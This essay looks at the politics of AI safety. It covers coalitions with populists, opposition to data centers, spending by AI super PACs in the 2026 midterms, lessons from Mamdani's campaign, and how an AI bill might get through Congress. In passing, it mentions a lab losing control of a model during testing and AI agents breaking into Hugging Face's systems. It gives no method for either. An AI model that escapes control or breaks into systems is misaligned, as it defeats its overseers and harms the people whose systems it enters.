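A rule against chatbots in schools would have almost no direct effect on extinction risk, because a lab could obey it and still train the model it had planned. Supporters would have to hope that a narrow law would lead to a broader one, and Britain's experience offers some support for this. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father spoke publicly about the harmful posts that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the material Molly had seen, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

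That law has grown to cover more products and more kinds of content, but it still regulates what reaches the public. A lab can lose control of a model during testing, as OpenAI did in July, and a law about products would apply too late. To reduce existential risk, a child safety law would have to give the government some power over what happens inside the labs.

A tax on replacing workers would make AI more expensive for the labs' customers, leaving the labs less money for bigger models. The effect would probably be small, since investors fund the labs based on what they expect later models to do. But the idea is popular. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports on a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters commissioned by Working Families Power, a progressive group. At least 80% wanted the government to support retraining for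 people who lose their jobs to AI, and respondents wanted corporations to pay taxes toward it.

But such a tax could eventually make superintelligence harder to stop. If retraining or monthly payments depend on money from automation, a pause would cut that money, giving recipients a reason to oppose the pause. Public ownership of shares in AI companies, which both Trump and Bernie Sanders proposed in June, creates the same problem. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and few of its politicians campaign for less drilling.

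All three laws may be worth passing for reasons other than extinction risk. A campaign that also wants to prevent extinction has to add a demand that would do so, such as a limit on training more powerful models, and keep it in the bill.

### Supporters who get what they came for

In Leicht's view, that demand would be the first one dropped once AI safety became what Transformer calls an "omnicause". Data centers are the obvious place to look for evidence of this, because they have brought so many people into AI politics.

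In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, described by Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, people most often cited environmental damage (28%), followed by noise and other effects on quality of life (15%). Another 10% mentioned utility costs, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A developer could address most of these complaints by supplying its own clean power, recycling its water and limiting noise, without changing what AI it trains there. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

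The exit polls suggest the two are closer than that. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centers in their communities, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Telling them that data centers help run GPS and Netflix did little to persuade them, because those services already seemed to work fine. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, heard voters complain less about any one thing AI did than about a world that was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

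People who oppose data centers may talk about water because a county council can do something about it. If so, their answers to pollsters understate how much they dislike AI itself, and some of them will stay angry after the developer has fixed the water problem. Others will stop campaigning, as people usually do once they win. Nobody knows how many people are in each group. A sensible campaign would find out early by asking its data center volunteers to do something about frontier models, such as calling a senator, while they still need the campaign's help.

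McCoy replies to Leicht that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence without allies. An AI safety group that stays outside a coalition may not even hear about the arguments inside it, which is a good reason to join. Since the group could still lose those arguments as a member, it also has reason to agree with its partners in writing, before the bargaining begins, on which limits on frontier models they will all insist on.

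### The left's doubts about advanced AI

Some potential partners would find it hard to insist on such limits because they think superintelligence is a fantasy. Kagan-Kans traces this view largely to a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that produce plausible words without knowing what they mean. The idea spread from academics to magazines and social media. The Nation wrote that AI knows things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5, and the technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

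People who believe AI is only autocomplete have to explain why investors have spent trillions on it, and they usually answer that the companies have fooled everyone. The left has some reason to think so, because technology companies made grand promises about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and both disappointed. To these skeptics, a warning that AI might kill everyone is just another boast about how powerful the product is.

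The argument was always weak, because describing how a machine works doesn't settle what it can do. Kagan-Kans compares it to the claim that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the air. Predicting the next word well enough, across billions of examples, may require a model to represent a good deal about the world, and developers now also train models to work through problems step by step. By the summer of 2026 the argument was also out of date, because the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems had done so whether or not they understood anything.

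Skeptics could still join the alliance, since they dislike the companies as much as anyone and would lose nothing from a ban on a machine they think nobody can build. But they wouldn't make sacrifices for that ban. If the industry offered cheaper electricity and a retraining fund in return for dropping limits on superintelligence, they would gladly accept. Those who expect the AI bubble to burst may not see much need for a law.

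This attitude is becoming less common among politicians on the left. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026), written for the British left, rejects the idea that AI is fancy autocomplete or a marketing ploy. It reports that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez treat AI that matches human intelligence as a near-term possibility. But it argues that Britain shouldn't copy the American campaign against AI, because the country depends too much on American technology investment. People on the left who take advanced AI seriously may want a share of the profits instead of a pause.

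Sanders went further, proposing by September to outlaw superintelligence. Transformer reports that he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and is Sanders's partner on the bill, came to accept existential risk by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Neither man had to change his view of billionaires to reach this position.

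Their support matters more to the alliance than left-wing magazines' views on chatbots. Someone may eventually have to turn down a good bill on jobs and electricity because it leaves the labs free to build superintelligence. Unions would be angry, but they would be more likely to forgive Sanders than a researcher from Berkeley.

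## What elections show about populist tactics

Zohran Mamdani's victory is the main reason to take themayadecline's advice on campaigning seriously. Mamdani was polling at 1% in February 2025, according to Techdirt's *Mamdani’s Win Shows That Believing In Something Beats Performative Hatred*. He won the Democratic primary that June and the general election in November. About 100,000 volunteers knocked on three million doors for his campaign. But one victory can't show which of a campaign's methods mattered, or whether they would work in a campaign to pass a law rather than elect a candidate.

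### What was in place before July 2025

Andrew Epstein, the communications director for Mamdani's campaign, describes the campaign's start in ZNetwork's *How Zohran Mamdani’s Campaign Crafted a Winning Message*. When Mamdani entered the race in the fall of 2024, reporters told Epstein that it would be about crime or corruption. Mamdani thought it should be about the cost of living and had already chosen three policies to make the point: a rent freeze, fast and free buses, and universal childcare. Epstein says polls didn't yet show how much costs worried people, because voters had learned not to expect politicians to do anything about prices.

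The campaign therefore set out to raise the salience of an issue, as the LessWrong essay proposes doing for AI. The campaign's task was easier because New Yorkers already paid rent every month and only had to be persuaded that a mayor could help. An AI campaign has to persuade people that a government can prevent a disaster they have never experienced.

Much of the volunteer organization also predated the campaign. The New York chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) had spent years training people in local races. Its leaders bet that a Mamdani campaign could mobilize left-wing activists, tenants of rent-stabilized apartments and Muslims, the Wisconsin Muslim Journal reports. More than 40% of New Yorkers lived in rent-stabilized housing. Only about 12% of the city's more than 350,000 registered Muslim voters had voted in the previous mayoral election. Most campaigns ignore people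 who rarely vote, but Epstein says this one wanted to talk to any New Yorker.

The campaign's videos and canvassing helped each other. For one video in January 2025, Mamdani knocked on the doors of people who had just given money to a mayoral candidate for the first time and asked them why. Later, canvassers met voters who had been watching a Mamdani video when the doorbell rang. Epstein argues that this combination made following the candidate online feel like an invitation to join something.

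Mamdani beat former governor Andrew Cuomo by about 56% to 44% in the final count of the primary. Maya Handa, almost certainly the essay's author, took over the campaign the following month. In November Mamdani won just under 51% of the vote, against 41% for Cuomo, running as an independent, and 7% for the Republican. The published totals for volunteers and doors combine both elections, so they don't show how much of the canvassing happened under Handa. But the message, the three policies, the field director and the style of the videos were all in place before Handa took over. Handa ran a mass volunteer campaign that already existed, while the AI safety movement first has to create one.

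Two of Mamdani's other advantages would be hard to copy. Brookings' *Why Zohran Mamdani's victory matters* calls him a generational talent and says even hardened political professionals agreed. Epstein thinks many young and Muslim voters listened to the housing and childcare plans only because Mamdani had earned their trust over Gaza. An AI campaign that won trust this way would take on the kind of second cause that many in the movement want to avoid.

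### What canvassing can do

Political scientists test canvassing by randomly choosing which voters to visit and comparing them with voters who weren't visited. Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran the best-known early trial in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1998 and found that a conversation at the door raised a person's chance of voting by about 9 percentage points. Later trials have mostly found smaller effects, but canvassing still usually increases turnout more than mail does.

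Changing whom people vote for is much harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in general elections was zero. By the fall, most voters know which party they prefer, and a canvasser rarely changes that. Contact could change votes in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels give voters less guidance.

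Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions in general elections. Contact long before election day sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. The second exception is encouraging for Guardrails Alliance, because taking AI money might count as such a position. But the group would still have to find those voters, which is expensive, and it can't tell from its own poll who would switch.

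A rough calculation suggests that canvassing alone didn't elect Mamdani. If a quarter of the three million doors opened, and each conversation raised one person's chance of voting by 4 percentage points, canvassing would have added 30,000 voters, not all of them for Mamdani. He beat Cuomo by more than 200,000 votes in November. The calculation leaves out people whom canvassers persuaded to change sides, who were probably more common in the primary. It also leaves out what 100,000 volunteers said to their own friends and families, which may have mattered more than what they said to strangers.

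### Mamdani's candidates in 2026

Mamdani's later endorsements show that election results depend heavily on local organization. In April 2026 he backed Lindsey Boylan in a special election for a City Council seat on Manhattan's West Side. Boylan lost badly to Carl Wilson, who had been chief of staff to the previous member.

In *Double or Nothing*, Lange writes that Boylan had long odds from the start. In two earlier campaigns for other offices, Boylan had won only 22% and 12.5% of the vote in the district. Outside groups spent close to half a million dollars to help Wilson, and nobody spent a comparable amount on the other side. But Lange puts the most weight on Boylan's lack of a large group of volunteers in the district. DSA had not endorsed Boylan, and Boylan's famous supporters had their most loyal followers in other parts of the city. Wilson had the support of the neighborhood's elected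 officials and Democratic clubs.

Two months later, all three congressional candidates Mamdani had endorsed won their primaries, according to FOX 5 NY's *Mamdani-backed candidates win New York House primaries, oust 2 incumbents* (2026). Darializa Avila Chevalier beat Adriano Espaillat, a five-term incumbent, and Brad Lander beat Dan Goldman. Claire Valdez won an open seat with DSA's support in what Lange calls the country's most left-leaning electorate. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had campaigned against Mamdani's candidates.

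The populist left can therefore beat well-connected Democrats, even when Mamdani isn't running. But Boylan had a populist message and the backing of the mayor and the Working Families Party, and still lost to a candidate with stronger local ties. In most of the country the AI safety movement would be in Boylan's position, with well-known supporters and donors elsewhere but few local members.

### From electing a mayor to passing a law

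Some commentators think Mamdani's victory means little outside New York. The Connector's *Will Mamdani's Movement Avoid "the Obama Trap"?* cites the columnist Ross Douthat, who argued that left-wing politics like Mamdani's won't be popular in swing states. That is a fair objection to copying Mamdani's program, but a weaker one to copying his methods, since a conservative group can also choose three simple demands and train volunteers to talk about them.

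The bigger problem is that campaigning for a law can be more open-ended than campaigning for a candidate. An election has a date, so volunteers know when their work will end and when they will learn whether it succeeded, but a bill can sit in a committee for years.

The volunteers may also disappear once their candidate wins. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, his team moved its volunteer network into the Democratic National Committee, and it never became the independent force many members had hoped for. Waging Nonviolence's *Veteran organizer Marshall Ganz sees a path to power under Trump* (2025) suggests that Mamdani's success in office may likewise depend largely on keeping his volunteers involved. He had campaigned partly on what higher taxes on the rich could pay for, and in the spring of 2026, months after winning, he was still fighting the state government for those taxes.

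Epstein worked in the state legislature in 2021, when socialists and progressives helped pass a budget that raised taxes on the wealthiest New Yorkers and created a fund for undocumented workers who had lost their jobs. He credits a combination of outside pressure and inside bargaining, made possible by a Democratic supermajority in the state senate, a governor weakened by scandal, and desperate need after the pandemic lockdowns. The budget is better evidence for the essay than Mamdani's election, because it was a law that rich people opposed. But it passed in one of the most Democratic states, in an unusually favorable year.

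### The race for Alex Bores's seat

The first big electoral test of AI money was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future, the industry's network, chose him as its first target. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) noted that Bores wasn't close to being the frontrunner at the time.

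Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million to stop Bores, and the Anthropic-funded Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million to help him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites CNBC. Other groups that wanted regulation brought the total on Bores's side to $19 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of a Politico investigation. The two sides' spending adds up to about $27 million, which matches the figure in the title of Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

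Guardrails Alliance launched only five days before the primary, after early voting had begun, and its $250,000 of advertisements came to about 1% of what the two sides spent. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of how well its tactics work.

There is a little more evidence about backlash. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin is an AI safety advocate, but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) similarly reported that the advertisements seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

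But Bores's supporters also spent $19 million telling voters about him. Nobody can tell how much of his rise came from that advertising and how much came from anger at the industry.

Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Lasher, was not an industry ally. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, Axios reports. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores instead, according to Encode AI. But keeping Bores out of Congress was never the network's only aim. In his concession, Bores said the "AI oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them, WYSU (2026) reported. A politician deciding whether to write a safety law could conclude from this race either that voters will rally to the law's author or that the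 author will lose anyway.

The race hurt Leading the Future more among its donors than among voters. After Bores lost, employees protested and Greg Brockman later decided to stop giving, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Making the money toxic may sway donors, who have to explain their donations to colleagues, faster than it sways voters who see a 30-second advertisement.

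### What each network spent and won

Estimates of total spending depend on what people count. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm cycle, by its own figures, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Gage counts only money that groups reported spending directly for or against federal candidates. By 6 November, this came to $44.4 million for all the groups that wanted stricter rules, including the AI populists, and $27.9 million for the industry's side. The larger totals probably include issue advertisements and other costs that Gage leaves out. Even Gage's figures were provisional, because post-election reports to the Federal Election Commission were not due until 3 December.

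The side that wanted regulation was therefore not a poor underdog, although Guardrails Alliance was. Guardrails Alliance reported nearly $400,000 in cash in July, while Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races than Public First, but it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published, while Public First won 10 of 17. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections and lost all of them. The most surprising loss was in South Carolina, which President Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Senator Darline Graham lost there to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

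Public First's results are more revealing, because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats in competitive House races won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, while most of its Republicans lost. The candidates had the same donors and a similar interest in AI rules, so their party seems to have decided the outcome. The Republican losses aren't evidence that conservatives rejected AI safety, and in a good Republican year the results might have been reversed.

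Very few of the advertisements mentioned AI. One praised a Republican by quoting Trump, and another praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). In a Montana Republican primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 to help his opponent. Money can win such a race without voters learning what the donors want, so the result doesn't show what voters think about AI.

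Both networks also spent most of their money before the fall. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI. Leading the Future instead said that money does more in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Kalla and Broockman's research supports that reasoning. Public First also pulled back in the fall, although the public mostly agreed with it, so public opinion probably doesn't fully explain the drop in spending.

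Primaries also exposed a conflict between AI safety's richest donors and the populist left. In March, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina hold off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). The same month, both AI networks opposed progressives in Illinois who wanted relatively heavy regulation and higher taxes on the rich (AP, *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois*, 2026). Foushee later promised strict federal rules for AI, so the money may have served its purpose. But organizers who lost those races will want to know which side an AI safety group was on.

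### The claim of "11 for 11"

After the election, Politico reported that every candidate the AI populists had targeted had lost. Gage gives the record as "11 for 11." Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates, and Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic operatives, targeted six. Jon Husted was on both lists, so the total was ten different candidates.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Group that targeted the candidate |
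|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Husted | Republican | Ohio, Senate | Both |
| Roger Marshall | Republican | Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together |
| Juan Ciscomani | Republican | Arizona, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Tom Barrett | Republican | Michigan, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Derrick Van Orden | Republican | Wisconsin, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Rob Bresnahan | Republican | Pennsylvania, House | Tomorrow Together |
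| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jay Feely | Republican | Arizona, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jimmy Gomez | Democrat | California, House | Guardrails Alliance |

How impressive ten out of ten is depends on how likely these people were to lose anyway. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the groups' involvement, and the races were independent, the chance that all ten would lose is about 35%. If each had a 70% chance, it falls to about 3%. The record therefore needs explaining only if the targets had a fair chance of winning.

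The national swing alone could explain these results, because the races were not independent, and whatever hurt Husted in Ohio also hurt Marshall in Kansas. Democrats took both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The popular vote had not moved so decisively in one cycle since the election after Watergate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026).

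Suppose that before the election a Democratic wave was as likely as not, and that each of the nine Republicans had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 45% chance otherwise. Each then had a 70% chance of losing overall. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 4% of the time. Because the same wave affects all of them, the chance is instead about 32%, and it rises to about 63% once the wave is known to have come. These numbers are invented, but a shared swing makes a clean sweep much less surprising under any similar assumptions.

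Campaign groups also pick opponents who look beatable. Guardrails announced its general election advertisements in October, when it was already clear which Republicans were at risk of losing. Republicans also lost more than 30 other House seats where neither group had targeted the candidate.

Other issues could easily have caused the wave. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times blamed tariffs, gas prices and immigration raids. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said the war with Iran and its effects at home were among voters' top concerns. He thought the party's ties to big tech companies had certainly not helped, though.

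A fairer test would compare margins instead of counting wins. If the nine Republicans lost more ground than similar Republicans whom nobody targeted, the advertisements might have had some effect. But some of the targets' opponents were also campaigning against data centers. Rebecca Cooke beat Van Orden and Paige Cognetti beat Bresnahan with that message, while in Michigan Will Lawrence built his campaign against Barrett around a fight over local data centers. A good result in these races might owe more to the candidate, who could campaign on the issue all year, than to a super PAC that arrived near the end.

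That would still be useful to the AI populists. ynet reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, and another 387 attacked big technology companies directly. Candidates evidently thought the subject would help them. They may have been wrong, but they were no longer too afraid of the industry to bring it up.

### Why Jimmy Gomez lost

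Both candidates in Gomez's Los Angeles district were Democrats, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. California sends the top two candidates from its primary to the general election regardless of party. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old community organizer with DSA's support, led him 59% to 41% the day after the election, according to FOX LA's *California House District 34* (2026).

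Guardrails spent heavily for a group of its size. It spent $300,000 supporting Gonzales-Torres, and also spent money against Gomez. UA.News and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* both summarized the same TechCrunch report, but the first gives more than $1 million as the total for the campaigns against Gomez and Flint, while the second gives more than $1 million for each. The lower figure fits better with the $1.2 million that Guardrails had announced in October for three races.

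But Gomez had a much bigger problem than AI. In August the House Ethics Committee announced that it was examining whether he had committed sexual misconduct, and days later lawyers for a woman accused him of sexual assault. Gomez denied wrongdoing but admitted to mistakes outside his marriage. He then turned down interviews and stopped making campaign appearances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allegations against Rep. Jimmy Gomez fuel momentum for DSA-backed challenger Gonzales-Torres* (2026).

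He had been vulnerable even before that. In 2022 he beat another Democrat, David Kim, by only about 3,000 votes, according to AP's *Democratic U.S. Rep. Gomez triumphs in California district* (2022). Justice Democrats, the group that had helped Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez win her seat, endorsed Gonzales-Torres in September 2025, nine months before Guardrails existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Influential left-wing group seeks to oust L.A. Democratic congressman* (2025) predicted that Gaza and donations from AIPAC would be the central issues in the race.

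Gonzales-Torres included AI in the victory statement, declaring that Los Angeles didn't belong to AIPAC, "Crypto or Big AI" or corporate developers, according to Truthout's *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California*. But AI was one item on a list of moneyed interests, and a scandal had already wrecked the incumbent's campaign. Guardrails may have widened the margin but almost certainly didn't decide the race. It did show other Democrats that their party membership would not protect them.

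### Tech money that voters did not punish

Elsewhere in California, the industry's spending was very successful. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state legislative races, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat union-backed progressives. At least nine business-backed candidates won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026).

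One of the losers was Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker endorsed by the state Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Bernie Sanders. In April, the campaign's own polling showed Briceño well ahead of the closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido before the June primary, and Briceño did not reach the general election. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

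This is the best evidence against the idea that voters will punish tech money as soon as somebody points it out. Candidates and critics did point it out, and the newspaper concluded that the backlash against billionaires had not reached these races. Guardrails could reply that state legislative campaigns get little attention and that the donors wanted many things besides weak AI rules. Only one of the committees, funded by Meta, said it aimed to elect people friendly to AI. But most such money is spent this way, and a tactic that works only when voters are already paying close attention will miss a lot of it.

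Larsen's role would complicate any attempt to name the donors. He was a main funder of Grow California, which spent $24 million backing moderates over more left-leaning Democrats. Gage also links him to You Can Push Back, an ally of Public First that wants stricter AI rules. Union members and AI safety researchers could therefore have good reasons to view the billionaire differently.

### Data centers on the ballot

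The industry's clearest defeat came in votes on ballot measures, not candidates. Gage counts 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Party labels can't explain these results the way they can explain a House race, and both Republicans and Democrats must have voted for many of the restrictions.

The revolt was less national than the number suggests. Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some measures banned data centers, while others only changed zoning rules or required developers to get approval. Opponents also tend to put a question on the ballot where they expect to win. The Cato Institute favors light regulation, so it has reasons to play down the results, but its points about location and content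 are fair. Winning 40 of 41 is still remarkable, because opponents of new development usually lose some of these votes.

The results for candidates were less clear. Voters can reject a data center near their homes and still choose a governor for other reasons. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports an analysis by Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, in which Democrats for governor who opposed data center bans did better than those who supported them. Kovacevich's members have an interest in that finding, and the analysis compares candidates in very different states. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa used unease about data centers to help defeat Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry before ordering a pause.

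The measures show that people will vote against the AI industry when the question is concrete and the decision is theirs. They don't show that the same people would vote to limit how powerful an AI model can be, since voters could object to a noisy building without having any opinion about superintelligence.

A better test would be a ballot measure to regulate frontier models. California, where several of the leading labs are based, lets citizens propose state laws by petition. A campaign there would have to explain the danger to people who don't live near a data center, and the companies opposing it could afford to answer every advertisement. Kalla and Broockman's findings suggest that canvassers could change more minds in such a campaign than in a race between a Democrat and a Republican.

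## Whether a left-populist campaign can get a law through Congress

A ballot measure can bind only one state, but themayadecline wants "transformational legislation", and most of that has to come from Congress. The midterms made such legislation more likely. From 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans favored in both.

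### Counting the votes

Democrats can pass a bill through the House on their own. In the Senate, members can block most bills by refusing to let debate end (a filibuster), and it takes 60 votes to stop them. A bill the president vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
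| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

These numbers assume that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes, but some Democrats may not. For example, Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, the industry's network, has formally endorsed Representative Ritchie Torres of New York. An override would be harder in the Senate. If Republicans win both runoffs, it would need votes from about one in six House Republicans but one in four Republican senators.

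Tax and spending bills can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A tax on AI companies might qualify, but a limit on training powerful models almost certainly would not, because its main purpose isn't to raise or spend money. The president can veto either one.

Democrats also have other priorities that compete with AI. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration, starting with votes on Medicaid and health insurance subsidies.

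### Getting past the president

During the campaign Trump promised to "veto everything" that a Democratic Congress sent him. By 20 November he had softened slightly and named healthcare as a possible area of cooperation, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). His statements on AI that month were also mixed. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He might sign a mild bill, but Congress would probably have to override his veto to enact a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

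Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He doubts that, at today's level of concern, a useful one could get the 67 needed to override a veto, so he looks for other ways to make progress. Congress could start with measures that both parties already like, such as making labs protect their models from Chinese theft and cracking down on chip smuggling. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, but sees signs that they too could win enough votes.

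Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills, such as the annual defense bill and government funding bills. A president who vetoes one risks leaving the military without a budget or shutting down much of the government. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

Trump has taken that risk before. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it left in place a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Two years earlier he had let much of the government close for 35 days in a dispute over money for a border wall. Putting an AI rule in a must-pass bill makes a veto riskier for him, but he may still think a veto is worthwhile.

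This year's defense bill may show what this route through Congress can achieve. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would cost one of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, but arguments about national security, not billionaires, persuaded Republicans.

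Some people on LessWrong expect much more from must-pass bills. Fresh Frier (2026), in *Fresh Frier's Shortform*, estimates about a 70% chance that government action will avert most short-term AI risks within three years. The forecast depends on banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps through the first spending bill of the new Congress. Another user, davelaing, asked what such a ban would cover. A law could forbid a lab from assigning a team of AI agents to design its next model. Forbidding engineers from using AI for everyday work on that model is much harder, even though the agents may gradually take over most of the job. Fresh Frier admits to making "a ton of assumptions", including that Trump wouldn't veto a spending bill over the ban.

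Wiblin's other two routes need neither a Republican vote nor the president's signature. Senate Democrats can question Trump's nominees for AI-related jobs and reject those whose views they consider dangerous. Committees in both chambers can make company staff answer questions under oath. Wiblin would ask what models the labs are training now, and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety results.

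Hearings are especially useful to populists because they put executives on camera and give campaigners something to organize around. Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print the subpoenas. But Democrats haven't settled who would run the hearings. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

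Wiblin doesn't think these four routes would be enough. He expects that changing Trump's mind, or finding enough votes to override him, will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks such an event would draw in many more politicians and voters, and that the message would then have to be simple, probably "ban superintelligence". A campaign like that is closer to the politics the essay recommends than to the inside game. Someone would also have to write a good bill in advance, because angry legislators who are new to the subject would have little time to write one.

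### Whether Republicans would stay

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats still largely agree about AI. Wiblin writes that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. The overall figure matches a September 2025 Gallup poll that Common Dreams quotes. Gallup didn't mention a party or politician in its question, so the poll can't show what Republicans would think of the same rules if Bernie Sanders were promoting them.

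Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act, and guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic. Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, wrote a bill that would make developers put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. The support of those three Republicans would leave a bill one vote short of ending a filibuster and eight short of overriding a veto. The eight votes needed for an override would probably come from the quiet sympathizers, who have the most reason to worry about looking like allies of the left.

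Climate policy is the usual warning of how an issue can become partisan. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two in five Republicans. Most of that gap opened because Democrats became more worried. Republicans became more skeptical in the few years after that.

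Congress divided as well. In 2003 a bill by John McCain and Joe Lieberman to cap greenhouse gas emissions failed in the Senate by 43 votes to 55, with six Republicans voting for it. In 2009 a larger bill passed the House with eight Republican votes but never reached a vote in the Senate. The next year Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his South Carolina primary badly, though he had angered conservatives on other issues too.

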